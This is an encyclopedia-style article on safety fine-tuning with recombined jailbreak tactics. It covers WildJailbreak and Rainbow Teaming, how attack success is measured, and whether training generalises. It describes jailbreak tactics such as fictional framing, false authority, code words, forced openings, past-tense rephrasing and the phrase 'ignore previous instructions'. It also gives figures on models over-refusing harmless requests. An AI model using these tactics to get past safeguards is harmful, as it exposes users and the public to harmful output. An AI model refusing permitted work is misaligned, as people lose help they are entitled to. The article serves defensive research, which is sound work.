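# Safety Fine-Tuning on Recombined Jailbreak Tactics

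## Jailbreaks, refusal training and what counts as held out

Safety fine-tuning on recombined jailbreak tactics is a method of making chatbots harder to misuse. Developers gather the tricks people use to get past a chatbot's refusals, have a program combine them into large numbers of new attack prompts, and train the chatbot to reply safely to each one. The two main public examples date from 2024. *WildTeaming at Scale* introduced WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts and replies from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The other example is the set of attack archives produced by the automated search method in *Rainbow Teaming*. It is less clear how well a model trained this way resists attacks outside its training data, and the answer depends a good deal on how one measures resistance.

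### Refusal training and the ways round it

A language model with no safety training may answer a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers correct this with refusal training. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they pair harmful requests with refusals and continue training the model on these pairs until it tends to refuse such requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice as widespread in industry. Many chat models also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between replies to train them further.

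People can phrase a harmful request in endless ways, and no dataset holds them all. Refusal training therefore works only as far as the model generalises from a few phrasings of each request to the rest, a point central to *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024). A jailbreak is a prompt written to exploit a gap in that generalisation, so that a safety-trained model complies with a request it would otherwise refuse. The harmful aim stays the same, and the difficulty, according to *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026), is recognising a familiar risk in an unfamiliar form. The direct request is called a vanilla prompt, and the disguised version is called an adversarial prompt.

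A tactic is one reusable trick inside a jailbreak. To get a model to explain X, which it would otherwise decline to do, an attacker can set the request inside a story, claim an authority they don't have, or combine the two in a story where a character with that authority needs to know about X. These two tactics give three jailbreaks, each of which can be worded in any number of ways and works equally well for other requests. Rainbow Teaming explicitly separates the tactic from the type of harm by sorting its prompts into a grid of ten harm categories and ten "attack styles", which include role play and authority manipulation. A newly worded prompt can therefore consist entirely of old tactics, so "held out" is ambiguous for jailbreak data.

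### Counting successes

Researchers usually summarise resistance as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as having drawn a harmful reply. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark that the WildJailbreak evaluation also uses, write it in this form:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the attack prompts, $f(x_i)$ is the tested model's reply, $y$ is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

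A program usually judges whether a jailbreak has succeeded. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and found that only 13 used human annotators. Some automatic judges search for stock refusal phrases and count every other reply as a success. Others are classifiers, or large language models given instructions about what harm means. The HarmBench classifier checks whether the reply is a clear instance of the behaviour requested.

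These judges do not agree. Wan and colleagues had eight of them score the same replies from two Llama models under one kind of attack, and the resulting ASRs ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama 2 the higher ASR (4.4% against 1.9%, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons), while OpenAI's moderation tool gave Llama 3 the higher ASR (7.7% against 3.5%). The human labels, all from one annotator, showed little difference between the two models. Some of the disagreement came from errors by the moderation tool, which read replies without the requests and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Such errors matter when evaluating safety training, because it produces many refusals. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) likewise concludes that the choice of judge affects how much a defence appears to improve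 safety.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic of judge error. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

A model that never complies has a true attack success rate of $\alpha = 0$, but its expected measured rate (ASR) equals the judge's false positive rate (FPR). If the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies, the difference between models with measured ASRs of 1% and 4% means very little. The judge's error rates can also vary from model to model. In one worked example, two systems both have true rates of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet their expected ASRs are 46% and 60%.

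Attack success rates (ASRs) are hard to compare without knowing the judge, the unit of counting and the settings. Some studies count one reply to one prompt, while others try many times per harmful request and record a success if any attempt works, which can only raise the figure. Andriushchenko and Flammarion rephrased harmful requests in the past tense and tried them on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. A single rephrasing succeeded for 57% of requests, and at least one of twenty succeeded for 88%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, so a 1% chance becomes 98% after 392 attempts. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens (word fragments) a model may generate before judging can also shift ASR by up to 30% under the phrase-matching judges common in earlier work.

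### Refusing too much

A model can also easily get a low ASR without being useful. Suppose a researcher tests three models on 100 harmful jailbreaks and 100 harmless requests that look suspicious.

| Invented model | Harmful replies to 100 jailbreaks (ASR) | Refusals of 100 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 70% | 1% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% |
| Tells most cases apart | 6% | 5% |

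A model that refuses every request would have the best ASR but be useless. The right-hand column measures over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A common example is refusing to tell a programmer how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Dziri (2024), in *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit*, points out that a judge of harm cannot detect this mistake, because the refusal and the correct answer are both harmless. Detecting it requires a separate judge of refusals and a separate set of harmless prompts.

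*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. With its original system prompt, the largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Xue and colleagues attribute this problem to fine-tuning on harmful requests and refusals, which teaches a model to react to "refusal triggers", cues in the wording of the training prompts, many of which are innocent. A model trained on jailbreak data may also learn to refuse requests because they are framed as a story or role-play, regardless of what they ask for.

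Evaluations of newer models can still confuse refusing with resisting jailbreaks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that an automated tree search for jailbreaks succeeded 5.02% of the time against Anthropic's Fable 5 and 8.75% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Much of Fable 5's apparent robustness came from declining to engage. It answered only 56.1% of a matched set of adversarial prompts, while Fable 5.1 answered 76.4%. When the analysis controlled for this difference, the success rates were closer, at 9.7% and 12.1%.

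### Four kinds of test

In most of machine learning, a held-out test uses examples that are not in the training data. Recombined jailbreaks meet this standard easily, because the generator can keep producing new prompts from the same tactics. Four kinds of test require progressively more novelty.

A same-generator test uses fresh prompts from the process that made the training prompts. WildJailbreak includes one, labelled "held-out in-domain", with 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless adversarial prompts. Rainbow Teaming's main test is also of this kind. Its search produced 15 archives of 100 prompts each against a single model, and the experimenters trained on 12 archives and tested on the 300 prompts in the other three. A good score rules out simple memorisation, but the model may still have learned patterns in the generator's writing. If an attack-writing program often uses certain openings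 or phrases, these can become refusal triggers in the sense of Xue and colleagues, and the test prompts will contain them too.

An other-source test removes that help by using attacks that other people collected or a different program wrote. For WildJailbreak, these include Do Anything Now (DAN), a collection of human-written jailbreak templates, and JailbreakTrigger, a set of simpler templates. Their wording doesn't come from the generator, but they may still use the same tactics. WildTeaming took its tactics from conversations with public chatbots, and people who try to jailbreak those chatbots plausibly borrow from templates in circulation. A model may therefore pass because it recognises a tactic it was trained on, even though the wording is new.

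An unseen-tactic test uses a trick that is absent from the training data. Rephrasing requests in the past tense was one such trick for the models of 2024. Direct requests succeeded against GPT-4o 1% of the time, compared with 88% when each request was given twenty past-tense attempts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense requests. When these refusals made up 5% of the training mix, the success rate of past-tense requests outside the training set fell from 74% to 0%, but refusals of borderline harmless prompts rose from 3% to 22%. Because the fine-tuned model had been trained on past-tense requests, its score is little evidence of how it would handle other tactics missing from its training data.

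Another design withholds a whole family of attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence that rescales some of the model's attention heads (components that govern which parts of a text influence which), includes separate training runs on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and machine-optimised strings. After training on plain requests alone, the model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% after training on all three families. Such results need careful interpretation because experimenters know only what data they added. The underlying model may already have been trained on attacks from the withheld family, and outsiders cannot check this for commercial models.

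An adaptive attack is one found or optimised against the model after its safety training. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that only this kind of test supports a claim of robustness. Their attackers know the defence and have ample computing power. They propose prompts, score the replies and revise the promising prompts. They broke 12 published defences, most with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Rainbow Teaming includes a milder adaptive test. Its fine-tuned model gave harmful replies to fewer than 1% of the held-out prompts, but to 39% of the prompts that the same search found when rerun on that model.

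Models do worse on adaptive tests than on fixed ones because an attacker with feedback can concentrate on the model's weakest points. A fixed test, even one full of unseen tactics, averages the model's behaviour over prompts chosen without looking at the model. On the recent Anthropic models, campaigns of 50,000 attempts with static disguises (encoding a request, splitting it up, wrapping it in a template) had confirmed success rates of at most 0.2%, well below what the tree search achieved.

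The order of difficulty is only approximate. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a small reasoning model whose safety training used only plain harmful prompts. The model held up well against several techniques its training had not covered, including past-tense rephrasing, but did worse on WildJailbreak prompts. A model can evidently handle one new tactic and still fail on a combination of familiar ones, so results for each of the four tests should be reported separately.

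### What earlier safety data lacked

Before 2024, researchers outside the large companies had little jailbreak data to train on. Developers of leading models kept their safety training data private even when they released the models, and public safety datasets contained mostly direct requests. *WildTeaming at Scale* quantified this shortage. Its researchers used GPT-4 to list the tactics in prompts from various sources, then merged tactics with near-identical definitions into clusters.

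| Source of prompts | Prompts examined | Distinct tactic clusters | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (safety training set) | 500 | 66 | 1.77 |
| Safety-Tuned Llamas (safety training set) | 500 | 66 | 1.82 |
| Safe-RLHF (safety training set) | 500 | 84 | 2.07 |
| DAN (jailbreak templates) | 666 | 510 | 6.57 |
| Real chat logs | 16,854 | 5,688 | 6.26 |

The contrast between 66 to 84 clusters in the safety sets and 5,688 in the chat logs overstates the difference, because the chat-log sample is 34 times larger than each of the others and a larger sample turns up more rare tactics. Tactics per prompt is a fairer measure because it does not grow with sample size. By that measure the gap is roughly threefold, about 2 in the safety sets against 6.3 in the chat logs. The DAN collection is nearly the same size as the safety sets, and its 666 prompts contained 510 clusters, six to eight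 times as many.

Selection explains part of the remaining difference. A filter kept only the chat-log prompts that could draw a harmful reply from a lightly safety-trained model, so the count compares proven jailbreaks with ordinary safety prompts. It can't be used to estimate how common such tactics are among all users. It does support the narrower complaint behind WildJailbreak, that developers who relied on public safety data in 2024 were training models to refuse plainly worded harmful requests but giving them little practice with disguised ones.

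## How the training corpora are made from jailbreak tactics

WildJailbreak and the Rainbow Teaming archives both contain many disguised harmful requests, but their tactics come from different sources. WildTeaming, the method behind WildJailbreak, collects tactics from real conversations and uses a language model to work several into each request. Rainbow Teaming starts from ten styles its designers chose and searches within each style for prompts that get harmful replies from one particular model. These choices determine which tactics a model is trained on, and therefore which later attacks are new to it.

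### Mining tactics from chat logs

WildTeaming begins with LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations with people who had not been asked to attack the chatbot. To find likely jailbreaks, *WildTeaming at Scale* first selected single-exchange conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the reply. The researchers included flagged replies because the tool sometimes misses subtly worded requests. Many flagged prompts are plain requests that use no jailbreak tactic. To remove these, they ran every candidate through Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept only the prompts whose replies the safety classifier Llama Guard judged harmful. That left 16,854 prompts.

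The researchers then read about 200 of these prompts and wrote a list of 35 seed tactics, each with a definition. Many tactics frame the request, for example by giving the model a role to play or claiming that the harmful act serves a moral cause. Others change the request's form by using code words for sensitive terms, adding irrelevant instructions, requiring a rigid output template, or supplying an opening line that commits the model to answering. A few, such as asking politely, are hardly tricks.

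GPT-4 extended the seed list of tactics. For each jailbreak, it wrote out the underlying request in plain form, compared the two, and listed the tactics that turned the request into the jailbreak. It matched each tactic to one on the seed list where possible, defined a new one otherwise, and gave an excerpt from the prompt as evidence. This produced 105,438 tactic mentions.

The researchers used an embedding model to merge these mentions into the 5,688 clusters. The model converts each definition into a vector, a list of numbers, so that definitions with similar meanings have vectors close together. A clustering program then grouped definitions whose vectors were close enough. Each cluster averages 18.5 mentions.

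The 5,688 clusters do not correspond one-to-one with separate tactics. Some clusters are too broad. A published example about playing a rule-breaking character also includes threats to the model's existence, which are a different kind of pressure. Other distinctions are very fine, and even the seed list has separate entries for requests disguised as play scripts, as conversations and as two kinds of data file. GPT-4 may also have often worded the definition of a familiar tactic differently enough for the program to treat it as new. LMSYS-Chat-1M yielded 2,526 clusters and WildChat 3,903, and the combined total is only 741 less than their sum. If merging the logs left the clusters unchanged, the two groups of users had just 741 tactics in common, which seems low for people attacking similar chatbots. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) gives a different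 figure for the public release, over 13,000 tactics.

Users also rely on some tactics far more than others. In *WildTeaming at Scale*'s ranking of common tactics, setting up a fictitious scenario has a 15.5% share, assigning the model a personality has 8.8%, and ordering it to ignore previous instructions has 1.7%.

The selection of chats limited which tactics the researchers could find. They used only single exchanges, so they missed tactics that build up over several messages. They also kept only jailbreaks that worked on Tulu2-7B, which probably excluded tactics that need a more capable model, such as writing a request in a cipher that a small model can't decode. Many of the sample excerpts come from people seeking erotica or hateful text, and the next stage applies their tactics to other kinds of harm.

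### Composing new attacks

Composition takes a plain harmful request $P$ and a random selection $T^i$ of $n$ tactics from the pool $\mathbb{T}$. An attack model, $M_{\text{attack}}$, then writes the disguised version $AP^i$:

$$T^i=\{t_1,\dots,t_n\}\sim\mathbb{T},\qquad AP^i\sim M_{\text{attack}}(\,\cdot\mid P;\,T^i)$$

For WildJailbreak, $n$ ranges from 2 to 7, and GPT-4 and the open model Mixtral-8×7B write the prompts. The two models produce different prompts even from the same tactics, which adds variety. Their instructions define each tactic, sometimes with examples, and require the new prompt to request exactly the same information as the original.

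Suppose the plain request is for a named person's medical history, and the program selects a false professional pretext, a fixed output format and an irrelevant distraction. The attack model might write a prompt in which a supposed archivist asks for a table to be filled in and discusses the table's fonts at length. Selecting a fictional world and a set of code words instead would produce a different prompt with the same aim.

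The selected tactics only approximately match those in the finished prompt. Under its instructions, the attack model should use as many of the selected tactics as it can unless they clash, and it may add others. *WildTeaming at Scale* notes that some selected tactics never appear in the finished attack.

Two filters then check each result. An off-topic filter rejects rewrites that have drifted away from the original request. It uses a natural language inference model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A low-risk filter rejects rewrites that hide the harm so thoroughly that nothing harmful is left. It is a version of Llama 2 7B that the researchers trained on 8,786 harmful and 7,486 harmless prompts. In the basic procedure, the attack model generates another rewrite whenever either filter rejects one.

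The researchers tested these choices by attacking Vicuna-7B, an easily jailbroken chat model, with 41 requests from HarmBench. Using both filters cut the average number of attempts needed for a success from 3.64 to 2.46, while the final success rate stayed at 95.1%.

With one random tactic per prompt, the method jailbroke Vicuna on 95.1% of the requests, compared with 92.7% for four tactics, a difference of only one request in the small test set. Combining tactics did help the method find several distinct attacks on the same request. The researchers measured how often it found one, two, three, four and five distinct successes within 30 tries, then averaged the five rates. The average rose from 65.4% with one tactic to 80.5% with four, and using five or six brought no further gain. Combining tactics therefore mainly made the successful attacks more varied, at least against a weakly defended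 model like Vicuna.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* criticises WildTeaming for pairing requests and tactics at random, without learning from earlier successes. This is a weakness for an attacker with few attempts, but it matters less for a training corpus, because concentrating on a few successful combinations would leave out the others.

### The four parts of WildJailbreak

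WildJailbreak contains 261,534 prompts with replies, in four parts.

| Part | Examples | Source of the prompts | Source of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4, across 13 risk categories | Refusals by GPT-3.5 |
| Vanilla benign | 50,050 | GPT-4, imitating the look of harmful requests | Answers by GPT-3.5 |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | WildTeaming rewrites of the vanilla harmful prompts | Refusals copied from the matching vanilla prompts |
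| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | WildTeaming rewrites of the vanilla benign prompts | Answers by GPT-3.5 to the rewritten prompts |

Only the tactics come from real users. GPT-4 wrote the harmful requests from five examples that the researchers had collected for each category. A program removed near-duplicates, and a classifier removed harmless requests. GPT-3.5 then wrote the refusals, with instructions to warn the user and suggest a legitimate alternative where possible. Many of the vanilla benign prompts follow the categories of XSTest, such as words with an innocent second meaning. Others are harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

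Copying the refusals trains the model to give the same output to a plain request and its disguised version, because the copied reply addresses only the plain request and not the story or claimed authority around it. Copying also avoids showing the jailbreak to GPT-3.5, which might have complied with it. The drawback is that the replies are less varied. The two harmful parts together have 132,778 examples but at most 50,050 different refusals.

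The adversarial benign prompts keep models from learning to refuse whenever a prompt contains a jailbreak tactic. For these prompts, the researchers used the low-risk filter in reverse, keeping only rewrites it classified as harmless. Of all the adversarial prompts, 51% are harmful and 49% harmless, so the presence of a tactic helps very little in predicting the right reply. Models trained on the adversarial harmful prompts without any benign examples refused many more harmless adversarial prompts.

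Some stock phrasing from the attack models remains in the text. The researchers thinned out harmful prompts with openings such as "Imagine" and "You are a", yet the phrase "imagine you are" still occurs 6,668 times in the adversarial harmful part and 11,588 times in the adversarial benign part. A model could learn from this corpus that the phrase is a weak sign of a harmless request, which could mislead it on prompts that people wrote.

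The researchers built WildJailbreak's same-generator test in much the same way, with several changes. The underlying requests come from HarmBench and do not overlap with the harmful requests in the training data. Each prompt received one to five tactics, and an editing step replaced common phrases with synonyms. From about 12,000 candidates, the researchers kept attacks that had jailbroken at least one of a group of weaker models. They did not apply this filter to the training prompts, which include attacks that may never have worked on any model. For the harmless half of the test, at least three people had to agree that each prompt was safe. There are 210 of these prompts according to the appendix, but 250 according to the main text.

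### Rainbow Teaming as a search over a grid

Quality-diversity search looks for a varied collection of solutions, each good for its type, whereas ordinary optimisation looks for a single best one. Let $f(x)$ be the quality of a solution $x$ and $d(x)$ its type. For every type $z$, the search tries to find the $x$ with $d(x)=z$ that has the highest $f(x)$. In *Rainbow Teaming*, the solutions are attack prompts, and quality means success at drawing a harmful reply.

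The method adapts MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. MAP-Elites keeps a grid, called the archive, with one cell for each type of solution, and stores the best solution found so far in each cell. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) restates two reasons for using it on jailbreaks. First, a prompt that works for one kind of harm may need only small changes to work for another, so a success in one cell can help fill other cells. Second, safety training needs a diverse set of attacks, and the grid enforces some diversity directly.

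Rainbow Teaming's safety grid has 100 cells, one for each pairing of ten risk categories with ten attack styles. The risk categories are violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, discrimination, fraud, cybercrime and terrorism. The attack styles are slang, technical terms, role play, authority manipulation, misspellings, word play, emotional manipulation, hypotheticals, historical scenarios and uncommon dialects. The researchers fixed both lists before the search began, so the search cannot add new styles. They did not mine the styles from users.

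The program uses three language models: a mutator that rewrites prompts, a target that replies to them, and a judge that compares the replies. The mutator and judge are instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B. The program first fills the grid by generating prompts for each risk category from scratch and rewriting them in the different attack styles.

Write $G[z]$ for the prompt in cell $z$ and $R[z]$ for the target's reply to it. An iteration takes a parent prompt $x$ from the archive and a destination cell $z'=\langle c'_1,c'_2\rangle$, where $c'_1$ is a risk category and $c'_2$ an attack style. The mutator $m$ applies the two features in turn, and the target $\pi_T$ replies:

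$$x' = m\big(m(x,\,c'_1),\,c'_2\big),\qquad r'=\pi_T(x')$$

The archive then changes by this rule:

$$G[z'] \leftarrow \begin{cases} x' & \text{if } G[z'] \text{ is empty or the judge finds } r' \text{ more harmful than } R[z'] \\ G[z'] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the parent is in the cell for criminal planning and role play, and the destination is the cell for fraud and misspellings. The program picks the parent uniformly at random, but it is more likely to pick destinations whose current prompts are weak. It chooses a cell with probability proportional to $e^{-F[z']/t}$, where $F[z']$ is the probability Llama Guard gives that the current reply is unsafe. The researchers set $t$ to 0.1, so a cell at 0.5 is about 55 times as likely to be chosen as a cell at 0.9.

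The mutator rewrites the parent as a prompt about fraud, then adds misspellings. A similarity check discards the result if it shares too many word sequences with the parent. Otherwise, the target model replies to it. The judge compares this reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt, without seeing either prompt, and picks the more harmful one. It repeats the comparison with the order swapped, because language models can favour a reply for its position. If the new reply wins the majority of comparisons, its prompt replaces the current one in the cell. The parent stays in its own cell.

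The similarity check discards about 24% of rewrites. When the researchers removed it, the attack success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike. Their overlap score within the archive, where 1 would mean identical wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. A search that rewards only success will copy one good trick into many cells, whatever style each cell is supposed to represent.

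*RainbowPlus* (2025), a later variant of the method, criticizes two other choices, arguing that keeping one prompt per cell limits diversity and that comparing replies in pairs is slow and makes little use of numerical scores. The first criticism is hard to dispute, since *Rainbow Teaming* itself lists the size of the grid as a limitation, but the case for pairwise judging is stronger. When *Rainbow Teaming* used Llama Guard's score to decide which prompt to keep, success rates rose according to Llama Guard but fell according to GPT-4, because the search had found prompts that exploited the scorer. The search also nearly stopped improving once the scores reached their maximum, while the pairwise judge could still rank one harmful reply above another.

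The process is slow, however. One iteration needs two calls to the mutator, one to the target and four to the judge, so a run of 2,000 iterations needs 14,000 calls, each of which handles a batch of prompts. A run produces 100 prompts, which works out to 140 batched calls per prompt. For their training experiment, the researchers completed 15 runs against Llama 2-chat 7B. They used only the prompts in the final archives, though earlier versions could supply more without further calls.

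To make training data, the researchers had a larger model, Llama 2-chat 70B, write refusals to the 1,200 prompts in the 12 training archives. They gave it a handwritten system prompt with instructions on how to behave. Every cell of the grid supplies 12 prompts for training and three more for the test, so every pairing of style and risk category in the test also appears in the training data.

### Mined tactics and targeted search compared

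| | WildJailbreak | Rainbow Teaming training set |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tactics | Chat logs | Ten styles fixed in advance |
| Tactics assigned to each prompt | 2 to 7 | 1 |
| Adversarial harmful prompts | 82,728 | 1,200 |
| Model under attack | None | Llama 2-chat 7B |
| Benign prompts | 128,756 | None |
| Source of refusals | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2-chat 70B |

A fixed list of styles is easy to control but reflects its designers' idea of a jailbreak. Role play and hypotheticals correspond fairly well to the personalities and fictitious scenarios that real users favour. Two of the five most common tactics in the logs, supplying the reply's opening line and adding irrelevant distractions, have no obvious counterpart in the grid. The grid also gives uncommon dialects as many training prompts as role play, even though few people use that style.

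The two methods also combine different things. WildTeaming deliberately puts several tactics into one prompt. Rainbow Teaming pairs a single style with a risk category, and a prompt ends up with two styles only by accident, as when a role-play prompt keeps its characters after the mutator adds misspellings. Rainbow Teaming would still file that prompt under misspellings in its archive.

Because Rainbow Teaming searches against one model, most of its prompts are known to work on that model, but their success on other models varies widely. The researchers gave each model four chances to reply and had Llama Guard judge the results. Prompts found against Llama 2-chat 7B succeeded 95% of the time on that model and between 48% and 67% of the time on four others. Prompts found against Mistral 7B, a less guarded model, succeeded 96% of the time on Mistral but only 1% of the time on Llama 2-chat.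 A developer protecting a well-defended model would therefore gain little from attacks found on a weak one.

WildJailbreak mostly avoids this dependence, although all its tactics come from prompts that worked on Tulu2-7B. Any developer can use it without running a new search. However, it cannot target a particular model's weaknesses, so some of its training examples will be attacks that the model already refuses.

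The Rainbow Teaming set has no benign prompts, so it has the problem that WildJailbreak's fourth part addresses. In its 1,200 training examples, a refusal follows every historical scenario and every piece of slang. Rainbow Teaming suggests mixing in ordinary helpful examples but leaves that to future work. Such examples would protect general usefulness, but they would do less to teach the model to distinguish style from harm unless some of them used the same ten styles.

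### How many combinations the training data holds

The number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of tactics, so even a large corpus may contain only a small share of them. At first sight this looks true of WildJailbreak. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) describes its adversarial prompts as the product of about 5,700 tactic clusters that WildTeaming composes systematically. From 5,688 clusters one can form

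$$\binom{5688}{2} = \frac{5688\times 5687}{2} \approx 16.2 \text{ million}$$

different pairs. A prompt with $n$ tactics holds $n(n-1)/2$ of these. If every number of tactics from 2 to 7 is equally common, the average is $(1+3+6+10+15+21)/6 \approx 9.3$ pairs. The 82,728 adversarial harmful prompts would then hold about 772,000 pairs. Even if none of them repeated, they would cover less than 5% of the total.

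The appendix of *WildTeaming at Scale* shows that this calculation uses the wrong pool. For the training prompts, the researchers sampled tactics only from the 500 most frequent clusters, varying the name and definition of each tactic within its cluster. *Dataset Featurization* (2025), which reproduced WildTeaming to compare it with another method, used the same pool and took four tactics, each from a different cluster.

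The answer for pairs is completely different with the smaller pool. If every cluster is equally likely to be selected and each combination appears $\lambda$ times on average, about $1-e^{-\lambda}$ of the combinations appear at least once.

| | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| Possible combinations of 500 clusters | 124,750 | 20,708,500 |
| Combinations assigned, counting repeats | About 772,000 | About 965,000 |
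| Average times each comes up ($\lambda$) | 6.2 | 0.047 |
| Share assigned at least once | 99.8% | 4.6% |

On these assumptions, the corpus includes almost every pair and very few triples. The assumptions may be too generous, because the published description does not state that each cluster had the same chance of being picked. If the program picked clusters in proportion to their frequency in the logs, two tactics that were each a tenth as common as the average would appear together an expected 0.06 times in the whole corpus, so most such pairs would be missing.

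The attack model can also drop assigned tactics when it writes the prompt. If each tactic had an independent 50% chance of appearing in the finished prompt, a quarter of the assigned pairs would remain, and coverage would fall from 99.8% to about 79%. The actual rate is unknown, and any tactics the attack model adds on its own would offset some of the loss.

The choice of pool also affects WildJailbreak's own test. The researchers drew the test tactics from the same 500 clusters used for training, although some of the 5,188 clusters they left out could have supplied a test of unseen tactics. Under the equal-chance assumption, nearly every pair of tactics in the test also occurs in training, but most sets of three do not. The test's requests, wording and larger combinations of tactics are new.

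Rainbow Teaming covers all of its much smaller space, with 12 training prompts in each of the 100 cells, but no cell combines two styles. Ten styles make 45 pairs, so covering every pair in each of the ten risk categories would take 450 cells, and the search would have to find a working prompt for each one.

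## Three views of what this training achieves

WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts probably contain most pairs of common tactics but few combinations of three. Whether the missing combinations matter depends on what a model learns from its training examples. If it learns to identify the underlying request whatever tactics are used, it could handle combinations that weren't in the training data, but if it learns to refuse only prompts that resemble those examples, it would be vulnerable wherever the corpus has a gap. New tactics would also create gaps in a corpus that had none. Researchers have based a view on each of these three possibilities, called coverage, local learning and the moving target respectively.

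### Coverage

The case for coverage starts with the fact that people who jailbreak chatbots copy and adapt each other's tricks, so the same tactics keep turning up in attacks on different models and for different purposes. WildJailbreak puts these tactics around harmful and harmless requests in nearly equal numbers, so only the request itself is a good guide to the right reply. Training should therefore push the model to base its reply on the request, and the model should resist new jailbreaks that use familiar tactics.

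*WildTeaming at Scale* attributes WildJailbreak's advantage over earlier safety data to its "diversity and comprehensive coverage". The grid in *Rainbow Teaming* is based on a similar premise.

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, extend the argument to tactics missing from the training data. They argue that "similarities among jailbreak tactics" help a trained model resist these too. For example, a model trained to recognize a false claim to be a doctor might also recognize a false claim to be a police officer. Their program writes harmful requests in the voices of invented characters, then disguises them with six published jailbreak methods, including ciphers and translation into less common languages. They concede that people will probably develop methods unlike any in their data, and suggest adding these to the program as they appear.

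The weakest step in the argument is the inference that mixed training data teaches a model to attend to the request. A model can also fit the data by learning thousands of narrower associations, some of them with the attack generator's stock phrases, and nothing in fine-tuning forces it to learn the general rule.

### Local learning

On the local-learning view, SFT mostly produces narrow associations. Many rules would reproduce the training replies, and a rule that reacts to familiar wording is easier to learn than one that depends on a request's consequences. When a prompt is very different from the training prompts, the fine-tuning data does little to determine the model's behaviour, and the model falls back on its general tendency to follow instructions. An attacker then only needs to find wording that the examples don't cover.

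Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that past-tense requests succeed because they lie outside the distribution of the refusal examples. Their account also has to explain why refusal training in English carries over to other languages, since changing the language seems a much larger change than changing the tense. They suggest that models represent the same idea similarly in different languages but represent past and present differently. If so, whether refusal carries over depends on the distance between the model's representations of the requests, which may be large even when the change in wording looks small to a person.

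This hypothesis makes the view harder to test, because anyone can say afterwards that the successful attacks were distant and the failed ones were close. The view makes firm predictions only if researchers can measure distance separately from whether the attack succeeds.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, come closer to such a measure. They fine-tuned a Llama model on plain harmful requests with direct refusals, along with ordinary helpful examples, and analysed its failures on jailbreaks with an informal version of a known bound:

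$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate, in this case the ASR, $d$ measures how far apart the training prompts and the test attacks lie in the model's internal representations, and $\lambda$ is error that training cannot remove. More training data can lower $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$, but a model may still do badly on new attacks if $d$ is large. In a plot of the model's internal representations, plain harmful requests were clearly separate from helpful ones, while jailbreaks were mixed in with the helpful ones.

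They blame the training replies as well as the prompts. They argue that a stock refusal is so easy to learn that the model relies on "superficial shortcuts" and makes little use of its existing knowledge about harm. To show that the model has this knowledge, they sampled up to 128 replies to each attack and judged the model by the best one, which cut the ASR sharply. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a model that refused just 2% of the time would produce at least one refusal in 128 independent tries about 92% of the time, whether or not it could recognize the attack as harmful.

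As a remedy, they propose training the model to reason about each request before answering. Reasoning does not guarantee a refusal either. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, sometimes flagged a past-tense request as possibly harmful and answered it anyway.

A supporter of coverage can accept most of this analysis, because Wang and colleagues' training set contained no jailbreaks and adding disguised requests is an obvious way to reduce $d$. A model that has trained on some attacks and still fails on others of the same general kind is harder to reconcile with the coverage view. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a model in a study of prompts that break off partway, which can lead a model to continue the text. After safety training on three categories of these prompts, the model became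 more vulnerable to most of the other categories. The paper concludes that the model had learned surface patterns rather than the underlying concept.

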